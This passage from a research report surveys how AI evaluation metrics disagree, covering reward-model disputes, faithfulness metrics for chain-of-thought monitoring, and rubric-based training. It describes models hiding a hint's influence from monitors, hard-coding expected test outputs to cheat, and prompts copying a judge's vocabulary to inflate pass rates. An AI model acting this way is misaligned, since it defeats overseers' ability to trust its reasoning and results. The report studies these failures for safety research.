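Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, because a word can only be replaced by another word. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, adapted the idea to text. They compared how well nine older language models predict which of two sentences people would consider more likely to occur. Each model's probability for a sentence served as a metric of how natural the sentence is.

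The search starts from a natural sentence *n* and looks for a new sentence *s* that solves this problem:

minimise log *p*(*s* | reject model), subject to log *p*(*s* | accept model) ≥ log *p*(*n* | accept model).

The method makes the sentence as improbable as possible under one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original under the other. Unlike in maximum differentiation, the second model's score may rise.

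One starting sentence was "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". ELECTRA was the reject model and GPT-2 was the accept model. Suppose the search has chosen to replace the fourth word, "ton". It looks through a shared vocabulary of 29,157 words for the one that lowers ELECTRA's score most while satisfying the constraint. The scores below are invented to show the rule.

| Fourth word | GPT-2 log probability | ELECTRA log probability | Result |
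|---|---|---|---|
| ton (original) | −40 | −45 | Starting point |
| lot | −37 | −43 | Allowed, but raises ELECTRA's score |
| gallon | −52 | −60 | Breaks the constraint |
| wealth | −39 | −48 | Best allowed replacement |

The search substitutes "wealth" and moves on to another position. It stops after eight attempts in a row without an improvement. In the actual experiment, the search turned this sentence into "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling", which is less probable than the original under ELECTRA and slightly more probable under GPT-2. Golan and colleagues then swapped the models' roles and started again from the original sentence, which produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys".

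For fast models, the search scored every possible replacement word. For slow ones, it estimated which words were most promising and stopped searching a position after five of them brought no improvement. Golan and colleagues generated 100 sets of sentences for each of the 36 pairs of models and kept the ten most controversial sets per pair. 100 participants then judged the selected sentences, the only step that needed people.

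On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, the nine models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices, and even a simple table of two-word frequencies did quite well. But on the pairs the method constructed, the three weakest models did far worse than chance, while GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA clearly beat the others.

For all nine models, including the strong ones, participants usually preferred a natural sentence to an altered version to which the model assigned at least as high a probability. A weak model was often enough to reveal a strong model's errors, which suggests that a safety metric that takes little compute could help to find the errors of a judge that takes much more.

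Golan and colleagues rely on the fact that if two models rank a pair of sentences differently, at least one ranking must differ from people's preference. The same reasoning applies to safety metrics only if they are meant to measure the same thing, and two bias metrics, for example, may not be.

### Disputed answers from a pool

Maximum differentiation seems well suited to safety metrics that are meant to measure the same property. For example, a search could edit an answer so that one refusal judge's score stays the same while another's verdict changes. But a literature search found no published study that had used the method on such metrics.

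The use closest to this report's question concerns reward models, which predict which answers people prefer. It follows a variant from *I Am Going MAD* (2020), a study of image classifiers. The variant searches a large unlabelled collection for the items that models disagree on most, instead of constructing new ones. The items are therefore natural, but the search can only find disagreements about items already in the collection.

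Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they looked for pairs of answers with the largest value of

|[*A*(*a*₁) − *A*(*a*₂)] − [*B*(*a*₁) − *B*(*a*₂)]|,

where *A* and *B* are the two reward models and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are two answers to the same prompt. The value is large when one reward model strongly prefers the first answer and the other strongly prefers the second. They took the ten most disputed pairs for each of the 45 combinations of reward models, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better. This required 450 judgements, compared with 10,000 for every pair of answers in the pool.

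The resulting ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, an established benchmark. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last of the ten, far below its position on the benchmark, and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs. This means that it usually lost when it disagreed strongly with another reward model, not that it is wrong three times out of four in general. Each dispute has one winner and one loser, so the average success rate must be 50%, and the ten models' average was 49.9%.

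The choice of reference judge made little difference. On 200 disputed pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models agreed with them almost as often. Luo and colleagues further trained a reward model on 4,500 disputed pairs. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599, but its safety score fell from 0.780 to 0.764, so disputed cases from general prompts may not help with safety.

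Safety researchers have also searched for disagreements, but between models rather than metrics. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) finds excessive refusals and ambiguous rules using prompts to which models respond differently. To compare metrics, researchers would need to score the same responses on each metric and look for conflicting scores.

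### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search can explore candidates that are too complex to sample or edit word by word, such as computer programs. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the general loop:

1. Create a population of candidates and score each one.
2. Select parents, favouring those with high scores.
3. Alter or combine the parents to produce new candidates.
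4. Score the new candidates, and choose the next population from old and new together.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Researchers usually optimise one metric and check others afterwards. They could instead search for disagreement directly by maximising the gap between two metrics.

In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's version of this method, a language model rewrites programs, using earlier high-scoring ones as examples. Kramár and colleagues used it to design misuse-detection probes. They started from a simple existing design and scored each new design by a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. One run produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

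The search found better probes. Weighted test error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final one, which closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best possible probe. But the improvement was smaller on test data than on validation data. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of the large early drop in validation error to random seeds that happened to suit the target. They reduced this noise by scoring each program with several seeds.

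Disagreement could come from data that the target left out, such as very long harmless prompts, as well as from noise. The false alarm rate on these prompts rose from zero for the starting design to 1.11% for an early AlphaEvolve design and 1.72% for the final one, even though overall test error fell at each stage.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the final design than it seems. The starting design missed 88% of attacks in very long prompts, so it was unlikely to raise many false alarms there. The final design missed only 5%, which may justify a few false alarms. The results also come from one run, and many of the study's estimates have wide error bars.

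Kramár and colleagues recommend several runs of increasing size, a scoring procedure that can withstand strong optimisation, and extra held-out metrics that the search doesn't optimise. They usually did a short run, examined the held-out metrics, worked out why these lagged behind the target, and fixed the problem before starting a longer run. This is a sensible way to build a probe, but the held-out metrics become less independent as evidence with each revision, because they influence each new version of the target. A final comparison needs data that played no part in these revisions.

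Much of the effort went into this cycle of repairs. The final AlphaEvolve design was also no better than the researchers' own best-tested design. When they compared the two, each had about an even chance of getting the lower test error.

### Searching over weights, outputs and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three search methods: changing an AI model's weights, choosing among its outputs, and changing its prompts.

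| | Weights | Outputs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | The model's parameters | Which sampled answer the system returns | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| Main cost | Training compute and data | Samples for each input | Trial runs and prompt length |
| What a person can inspect | Parameters that are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice made | The full text, but not its effects |
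| What the search may miss | Behaviour that training fails to discover | Answers too rare to appear in the sample | Behaviour that no permitted prompt produces |

Training the weights, for example on pairs of better and worse answers, can make a model often give an answer that sampling would almost never have produced before. Selecting from samples can't do this, but it needs no training and can find an answer that appears once in a few hundred samples. A prompt search may find a single sentence that changes behaviour a great deal. In a production system that the paper describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

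None of the three kinds of search is always best at finding disagreements. In the paper's five-output model, one version of the proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first, and the other overrates the most common output. The true reward starts at 0.31, and simple mathematical stand-ins for the three methods bring it to the following final values.

| Fault in the proxy | Weights | Outputs | Prompts |
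|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates rare outputs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Overrates the most common output | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the first fault, the prompt search nearly doubled the true reward and so missed the problem that selection exposed. With the second, all three searches exposed the problem. This shows that a search can look safe with one fault and fail badly with another, although the stand-ins are not realistic models of training or prompting, and the paper reports no new experiments on language models.

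A search that moves further from the original system does not necessarily find larger disagreements. The paper gives a counterexample with three equally likely outputs, all with a true reward of zero, and a proxy that gives one point to the second output. One method can only shift probability towards the first output, and it reaches a KL divergence of 0.280 from the original system. Another can only shift a little probability towards the second output, and it reaches a divergence of 0.013. The second method finds the larger gap between proxy and true reward, 0.40 compared with 0.33, because it shifts probability towards the output that the proxy overrates.

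### What a failed search shows

Two metrics are equivalent only if they agree on every system within their scope, so one confirmed disagreement is enough to show that they are not equivalent. To confirm a disagreement, researchers need the same controls as for a gain matrix, including fresh items and repeated measurements. Even a confirmed disagreement may be too rare or unnatural to matter in practice.

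A failed search shows only that the method found no disagreement from its starting points within its budget. Random sampling also gives an upper limit on how common disagreements are. If *n* independent samples contain none, then with 95% confidence disagreements make up less than about 3/*n* of the system's outputs, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples. The rarest output in the five-output model has a probability of 0.5%, so 100 samples would miss it 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 598 samples. This limit on disagreements applies only to the current system, and training could make that rare output common.

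Maximum differentiation and evolutionary search have no comparable limit, because each step depends on earlier ones. The word-replacement search stops when it finds no single-word change that helps, but changing two words at once might still work.

If we know how far optimisation has moved a system, we can bound, without any search, how much the gap between two metrics has changed. Suppose each metric averages a score between 0 and 1 over individual outputs. If the KL divergence from the original system is *d*, a bound in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* implies that the gap can have changed by at most 2√(*d*/2). When the system has moved very little, with *d* at 0.02, this limit is 0.2. Choosing the better of two samples raises it to 0.62, so the guarantee is of little use for serious optimisation.

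A failed search is more informative if researchers have first tested the search method on two metrics that are known to disagree. For a search over explainers, the Counterfactual Test and its correlational version would be a suitable pair. An explainer can score highly on the Counterfactual Test by repeating the input. If a search for high scores on that test doesn't find this strategy, the same method's failure to find a disagreement between two other faithfulness metrics is weak evidence that they agree.

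## What happens when models are trained towards one measure of faithful reasoning?

Training a language model towards one measure of faithful reasoning usually raises its scores on other measures, but the gains are uneven, and its score on one of them often falls. The main evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who measured most of the entries in a gain matrix for six faithfulness metrics.

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer. This matters for safety because developers and auditors read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a typical failure in which someone adds a misleading hint to a question and the model changes its answer to match, but its chain of thought hardly changes and never mentions the hint. A person monitoring the model would wrongly conclude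 that it had worked out the answer itself.

Researchers cannot check a faithfulness metric against the truth because they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that there may not be a single text that correctly describes that reasoning. Researchers have built tasks whose output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken, but the resulting labels depend on the tasks' design. For ordinary questions, they have only proxy measures of faithfulness.

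### Three faithfulness rates for the same answers

The proxies disagree even without any training. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 models with public weights 498 questions, each with several kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Three classifiers then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

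- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", rated 74.4% of the chains faithful.
- The same search, followed by a majority vote of three language models on the chains it had missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The gap between the second and third classifiers depended heavily on the kind of hint.

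| Kind of hint | Cases | Faithful by search and vote | Faithful by Claude | Only search and vote said faithful | Only Claude said faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

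For sycophancy hints, such as a professor's suggestion, nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction, so random error can't explain them. For grader hints, the classifiers gave opposite verdicts on 543 chains (19%), but these disagreements mostly cancelled out in the average, leaving the two rates almost identical.

Young traces the sycophancy gap to two meanings of "acknowledge". In a typical chain, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says it also arrives at B. The text search counts this chain as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Claude counts it as unfaithful because the chain does not present the hint as a reason for the answer.

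Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems closer to the definition of faithfulness, because the model had switched to the hinted answer and probably left out the hint's influence when it described its analysis as independent. But a few of the switches may have happened by chance, and Young had no human labels to check either reading against.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under search and vote but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

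Young trained no models, but training could widen the gap. A model rewarded by the text search would only need to write a matching phrase, much as an explainer can pass the Counterfactual Test by repeating its input. The risk is practical because *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes rewarding models for mentioning a factor when it changed their decision and omitting it when it did not. The result will depend on how the reward detects a mention. Sun and colleagues left hint-based metrics out of their study because the scores are so sensitive to the detection method.

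### Six ways to measure faithfulness

Sun and colleagues' FaithMATE framework covers two families of metrics. **Contextual** metrics compare the chain of thought with the input and the answer, usually by altering the chain. **Parametric** metrics alter the model's weights.

Four of the contextual metrics alter the chain and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

score = probability with the full chain − probability with the altered chain.

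For example, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3. The four metrics differ in how they alter the chain.

| Metric | Change to the chain of thought | Expected effect if the chain is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut off a third of it | The original answer becomes less probable |
| Adding Mistake | Replace one word with its opposite, then regenerate the rest | The original answer becomes less probable |
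| Filler Token | Replace all of it with dots | The original answer becomes less probable |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part, then regenerate the rest | The probability stays the same |

Higher scores are better on the first three metrics, but the ideal Paraphrasing score is zero. The untrained models all had negative average scores on Paraphrasing, so an increase normally counts as an improvement. But individual chains can score above or below zero, and these scores can cancel out, so an average near zero doesn't prove that rewording had no effect on individual answers.

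The fifth contextual metric, CC-SHAP, leaves the chain of thought unchanged. It uses Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among inputs, to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and how much to the chain of thought. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same pattern.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced the parametric metric. The metric splits the chain of thought into steps and trains a copy of the model to forget the content of one step, with a penalty that keeps the copy's behaviour on other text close to the original. If the copy then gives a different answer, the forgotten step presumably mattered. The original metric calls a chain faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer.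 Sun and colleagues also use the share of steps that change the answer when forgotten, which is 0.4 for two steps out of five.

This metric comes closest to testing the model's internal knowledge. But according to Sun, recent work found that making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores considerably, so some of the measured effect may be damage from the forgetting procedure.

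### From a metric to a training signal

To train a model towards one of these metrics, Sun and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and scored them on the target metric. They used the highest-scoring chain as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

They used these chains in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the preferred chains and ignores the rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both, by minimising

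−log σ(*β* × [log(π(*y*₊)/π₀(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋)/π₀(*y*₋))]),

where *y*₊ is the preferred chain, *y*₋ is the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to a chain, σ is the logistic function and *β* is a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred chain gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model.

Sun and colleagues trained three models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) towards individual metrics of faithful reasoning, on multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). They used five of the six metrics as targets and kept CC-SHAP only for measurement, because it took about five minutes per question. The parametric metric took about 20 minutes, and Early Answering took 0.04 seconds.

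Training usually raised the metric it targeted. DPO did so in 29 of 30 combinations of model, question set and target, and supervised fine-tuning did so in 26 of 30. By contrast, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that nine versions of a "faithfulness-aware" fine-tuning method all raised the model's unfaithfulness score, from 17.26 to between 18.75 and 20.45.

### Transfer between contextual and parametric metrics

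Training towards one of the four chain-altering metrics also raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. The size of the gain depended on the target metric and the question set. Training towards Filler Token produced about 83% of the gain from training directly towards the parametric metric on OpenBookQA, and 79% on LogiQA. For Early Answering, the share was about 67% on OpenBookQA but only 23% on LogiQA, while for Adding Mistake it was about 21% and 60%. A developer who tested only one question set could therefore choose the wrong stand-in for the parametric metric.

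In the other direction, parametric training raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable training target, and suggest that the training data explains why. About 95% of the chains chosen using the parametric metric also counted as faithful on the contextual metrics, but only 15% to 25% of the chains chosen using the contextual metrics were also chosen using the parametric one.

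The case for the parametric target is weaker than it looks from these counts. The LogiQA count has 25 cases instead of 30 because Sun and colleagues left out Llama3.1-8B with supervised fine-tuning, which did exceptionally badly on the contextual metrics. All four chain-altering scores fell in that run, and CC-SHAP rose by only 0.0001. The counts for contextual targets include the same model and training method. Including the run here makes the LogiQA count 24 of 30 and lowers the overall success rate to 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer from contextual to parametric metrics.

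A more direct comparison is how often each kind of target raised the four chain-altering metrics. With every run included, training towards the parametric target raised them in 36 of 48 cases (75%), while training towards one chain-altering metric raised the others in 96 of 144 (67%). The parametric target still did better, but the difference is too small to be conclusive, especially since the cases share models and questions and so are not independent.

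### Transfer among contextual metrics

Within the contextual family, training towards one chain-altering metric raised another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If gains and losses were equally likely, we would expect 36 on each dataset. The metrics therefore seem related, but a gain on one does not reliably come with a gain on another.

The best metric to train towards also depended on the dataset. Training towards Adding Mistake raised the other metrics in 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA, the fewest of any metric, but in 14 of 18 on LogiQA, the most. When models were trained towards a different metric, Early Answering and Filler Token each improved in 28 of 36 cases, while Paraphrasing improved in only 19.

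CC-SHAP improved in 42 of 48 cases after models were trained towards one of the other four measures. This is the broadest transfer in the study, and it is more convincing because CC-SHAP works differently from those measures. But the average gains were at most 0.033, and some models had little room to improve, such as Llama3.1-8B, which started at 0.98 out of 1 on LogiQA.

The results for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA with DPO show what lies behind the counts.

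| Training target | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (ideal is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Early Answering | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.1186 | 0.1911 | 0.1628 | −0.0383 |
| Filler Token | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.1495 | 0.0971 | 0.1752 | −0.0122 |

Training towards Adding Mistake nearly doubled the score on that metric, from 0.0966 to 0.1911. Early Answering went from 0.1208 to 0.1186, a change indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.042 to +0.036), as was the small gain on Filler Token. Paraphrasing moved further from its ideal, from −0.0222 to −0.0383, and the interval for that change excludes zero (−0.050 to −0.007). A developer who reported only Adding Mistake could therefore claim a large improvement in faithfulness that showed up on no other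 metric in the table.

Transfer differed in the opposite direction, where training towards Early Answering raised the Adding Mistake score by 0.0256, about 27% of the gain from training directly towards Adding Mistake.

Training directly towards a metric did not always raise it the most. Early Answering rose more after training towards Filler Token than after training towards Early Answering itself, which gives a recovered share of 173%. The best Paraphrasing score also came from training towards Early Answering. These results may be due to chance, since the intervals reflect variation between questions but not between training runs. Either way, direct training is an unreliable baseline here, so the recovered shares are rough.

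The training method also affects the result. On the same model and questions, supervised fine-tuning towards Adding Mistake raised the Early Answering score by 0.050, whereas the other method left it unchanged. The Paraphrasing score fell under both methods.

Some of the apparent transfer may come from fine-tuning itself, regardless of which metric it targets. Supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's Early Answering score on OpenBookQA by 0.027 to 0.063 whichever metric it targeted, and the largest gain came from targeting Paraphrasing. Accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose whichever metric was targeted, by an average of 7.8 points with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 points with DPO. Sun and colleagues compare each trained model only with the original. A control model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chains would have shown how much of both gains came from fine-tuning itself.

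### Sensitivity against invariance

Training towards Adding Mistake made Paraphrasing scores worse in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because Adding Mistake rewards a model for changing its answer when the reasoning chain changes, while Paraphrasing rewards it for keeping the same answer when only the wording changes.

A model that follows the meaning of its reasoning could in principle do well on both the Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing tests. Suppose a chain of thought about braking says that water reduces friction. The model's answer should change if someone replaces "reduces" with "increases", and stay the same if they replace it with "diminishes". But a model can also raise its Adding Mistake score by reacting more strongly to any change of wording, which would lower its Paraphrasing score.

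Bad paraphrases could produce the same pattern, since a model should change its answer if the rewording changes the meaning. To check, Sun and colleagues examined ten chains whose Paraphrasing scores fell after training and found that the paraphrases generally kept the meaning. That is a small sample, and in the one example they give in full, the score fell only from +0.0002 to −0.0010.

The explanation is also incomplete. Early Answering and Filler Token reward sensitivity too, so training towards them should also worsen Paraphrasing scores. But those scores improved in 7 of 12 cases after training towards Early Answering and in 8 of 12 after training towards Filler Token. This may be because these two metrics remove text, so a model can do well on them by relying more on its chain of thought, while only Adding Mistake rewards a strong reaction to a changed word. That would fit the results,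 but no one has tested it.

### What changed in the chains

Sun and colleagues read the chains of thought from Qwen2.5-7B whose scores rose most, to see what the training had rewarded. They read 20 for each of the four metrics that alter the chain. These came from only 27 questions, and 15 of those questions had chains in the top 20 for at least two metrics.

In the shared cases, the reasoning often came to fit the answer better, whether or not the answer was right. One question was which wheel would stop a car quickest. Before training, the model's reasoning supported dry brake pads, but its answer was wet ones. After training, its answer was still wet pads, but its reasoning was now that water increases friction by acting as a bonding agent. The Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92.

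This could improve monitoring, since a reader can now see the false belief behind the wrong answer. But the model may instead have settled on the answer for some other reason and become better at justifying it. Early Answering can't fully distinguish these two cases, because a persuasive justification can also make the answer more probable.

Eight of the other 12 questions appeared only on the list for Adding Mistake. On these, the model gave the right answer before and after training, but its chains became shorter, falling from 899 to 730 characters on average. A chain with less repetition has less text that could correct an inserted mistake, so the score may rise even if the model uses its reasoning in the same way as before. The training did not shorten chains in general, though. On LogiQA, the same model's chains averaged 284 tokens before training towards Adding Mistake and 283 after.

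The 20 cases with the largest parametric gains were mostly different ones, with at most three on the list for any one contextual metric. Some of these chains linked the supplied fact to the answer more explicitly, but others hardly changed. All these examples were chosen because they are extreme, so they show what the metrics can reward rather than what training usually does.

### Merging models trained towards different metrics

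Since each metric seemed to capture part of faithfulness, Sun and colleagues tried combining models trained towards different ones. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the changes that two training runs made to the original weights, the merged model adds

*λ*(*w*₁τ₁ + *w*₂τ₂)

to those weights, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the balance between the two changes and *λ* sets their overall size. This requires no further training.

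Merging models produced much larger gains than training towards a single metric. The merge of the Early Answering and Filler Token versions of Llama3.1-8B gave the best result on two metrics.

| Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (ideal is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Early Answering + Filler Token | 0.3764 | 0.2264 | 0.3799 | −0.0397 |
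| Early Answering + Adding Mistake | 0.3073 | 0.3311 | 0.3078 | −0.0248 |
| Early Answering + Paraphrasing | 0.2572 | 0.1867 | 0.2828 | −0.0322 |

Merging did not resolve the conflict with Paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues merged six pairs of trained versions for each of the three models, and all 18 merged models had Paraphrasing scores further from zero than the original model's. This happened even when both versions in a pair had improved the score separately. The Early Answering and Paraphrasing versions of Llama scored −0.0043 and −0.0122, but the merged model scored −0.0322. They also found that training towards Paraphrasing had changed Llama's weights in nearly the opposite direction to training towards the other targets, at least along the main axis of variation.

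The size of the other gains is puzzling. Training separately towards Early Answering and Filler Token raised the Early Answering score by 0.027 and 0.047, but merging the two models raised it by 0.256. Sun and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the objectives. Another possibility is that adding two similar changes moves the weights further in one direction, which amounts to stronger optimisation pressure. Scaling up the change from a single training run by the same amount could test this. Sun and colleagues report no accuracy for the merged models, so we can't tell whether merging made them less accurate.

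### How far the FaithMATE results reach

Training towards a single metric had small effects. Averaged over all metrics, scores rose by 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with supervised fine-tuning, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Counts of positive cases don't show how large the rises were, because a rise of 0.0005 counts the same as one of 0.05.

The optimisation pressure was also modest. Sun and colleagues scored the chains once, before training, so the models learned only from chains that the original model could already produce. Online reinforcement learning scores a model's new outputs throughout training, so the model can discover strategies that were absent at the start. Sun and colleagues ruled it out because most of the metrics take too long to compute. Metrics that mostly agree under their mild training could still diverge under the stronger training that frontier developers use.

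The models had at most eight billion parameters, and every question was multiple choice. The metrics need a fixed set of answers, so it isn't clear how to apply them to open-ended tasks. The parametric metric is also hard to use on mathematics and code, where making a model forget a number or an operator in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations.

The label "faithfulness" also covers properties that FaithMATE doesn't include. *GRACE* (2026) measures whether each step of a model's reasoning is faithful to a supplied text. Rewarding a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its task score lowered this faithfulness from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both faithfulness and task performance. The two judges agreed on the direction of change, but both measured only faithfulness to the text, and reasoning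 can be faithful to a text without showing why the model chose its answer.

Finally, FaithMATE can't show which metric is right. Sun describes it as a way to diagnose relationships between metrics, not to validate any of them.

### Metrics based on information flow

Jia and colleagues start from a definition of faithful reasoning instead of a particular test. Information should flow from the prompt (*P*) to the chain of thought (*C*) and from there to the answer (*A*), not directly from prompt to answer. This definition leads to three requirements, which they measure as follows.

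| Requirement | Meaning | Metrics | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain is enough to predict the answer | Entropy of *A* given *C*, according to a separate model | Lower |
| Completeness | Once the chain is known, the prompt adds nothing | KL-DE: divergence of *p*(*A* given *P*, *C*) from *p*(*A* given *C*) | Lower |
| | | Grad-DE: share of the answer's sensitivity due to the prompt | Lower |
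| Necessity | The answer depends on the chain | KL-Nec: divergence of *p*(*A* given *P*, *C*) from *p*(*A* given *P*) | Higher |
| | | Grad-Nec: share of the answer's sensitivity due to the chain | Higher |

The two KL metrics measure how much the answer probabilities change when the model loses access to the prompt or the chain. The two gradient metrics measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each part of the text.

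To validate the metrics, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on entropy and both gradient metrics. The difference on KL-Nec was statistically significant but in the wrong direction, so Jia and colleagues consider the metric unreliable on its own.

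The comparison is a weak test of all the metrics, including the one that failed. With only two models, an uninformative metric has an even chance of ordering them correctly. The metrics were also judged against how often each model acknowledged a hint, a measure that Young found to depend heavily on the classifier. Jia and colleagues say that the three requirements are logically independent, so a model could disclose hints more often and still depend less on its chain of thought. In that case, KL-Nec would be correct. If KL-Nec is flawed, Filler Token may have the same flaw, because it also compares the answer with and without the chain.

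KL-DE has a clearer problem because it depends on how confident the model is. Suppose there are two possible answers, and blocking the prompt lowers the probability of the model's choice by nine percentage points. A fall from 0.60 to 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.016, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives 0.071, more than four times as large. Training often makes models more confident, so KL-DE can change even if the model relies on the shortcut no more than before. Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE varied erratically with confidence in a trained model, while Grad-DE varied more smoothly.

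They then tried to make reasoning more faithful without using any of these metrics as a target. They kept the reward the same and tested four methods that change how reinforcement learning updates the model's weights. CoT Gradient lets only the chain of thought contribute directly to the update. Update Mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, which makes shortcuts less reliable. Gradient Mask blocks the learning signal along the direct route from prompt to answer.

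In one experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hint but seldom to mention it. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often. To test whether the answer also depended on the chain of thought, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the chain and measured which change affected the answer more. Under ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had about as much effect or more, while FACT gave a less consistent improvement. This test addresses the distinction between mention and dependence, over which Young's classifiers disagreed.

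The gains also carried over to a kind of hint that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong ones. The model followed wrong hints no less often after CoT Gradient than after ordinary training, but with CoT Gradient about 90% of the chains that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. Such disclosure became less common after ordinary training. CoT Gradient also did better on entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec.

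The metrics agreed less well about which method was best. In a third experiment, models repaired faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The chain of thought almost never revealed the cheating after ordinary training or Gradient Mask, but did so much more often after the other three methods. CoT Gradient had the best entropy score and the most stable disclosure, but Update Mask and FACT scored highest on Grad-Nec.

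## What happens when a model is trained on one grader's scores and marked by another?

When a model trains on a weak judge's scores, those scores tend to keep rising after a stronger judge's scores for the same answers have levelled off or begun to fall. Training on a better judge's scores closes most of this gap, but the model can still learn to give worse answers that satisfy the marking scheme.

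Comparing two judges that apply the same marking scheme is a cleaner test than comparing the faithfulness metrics. Those metrics differ in what they alter and how they score it, and either difference could explain why one score rises while another falls. Here only the judge changes, while the prompts, answers, criteria and arithmetic stay the same.

### Reinforcement learning from rubrics

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check whether medical advice is good. For open-ended tasks like this, developers use **rubric-based reinforcement learning**. Each prompt comes with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides whether the answer meets each one. The weighted sum of the verdicts is the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

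reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. An invented rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking the baby's age and 2 for not recommending a dose blindly. An answer that advises urgent care, doesn't ask the age and recommends no dose earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A stricter judge might find the urgent-care advice too vague to earn the 5 points and give the same answer 0.2.

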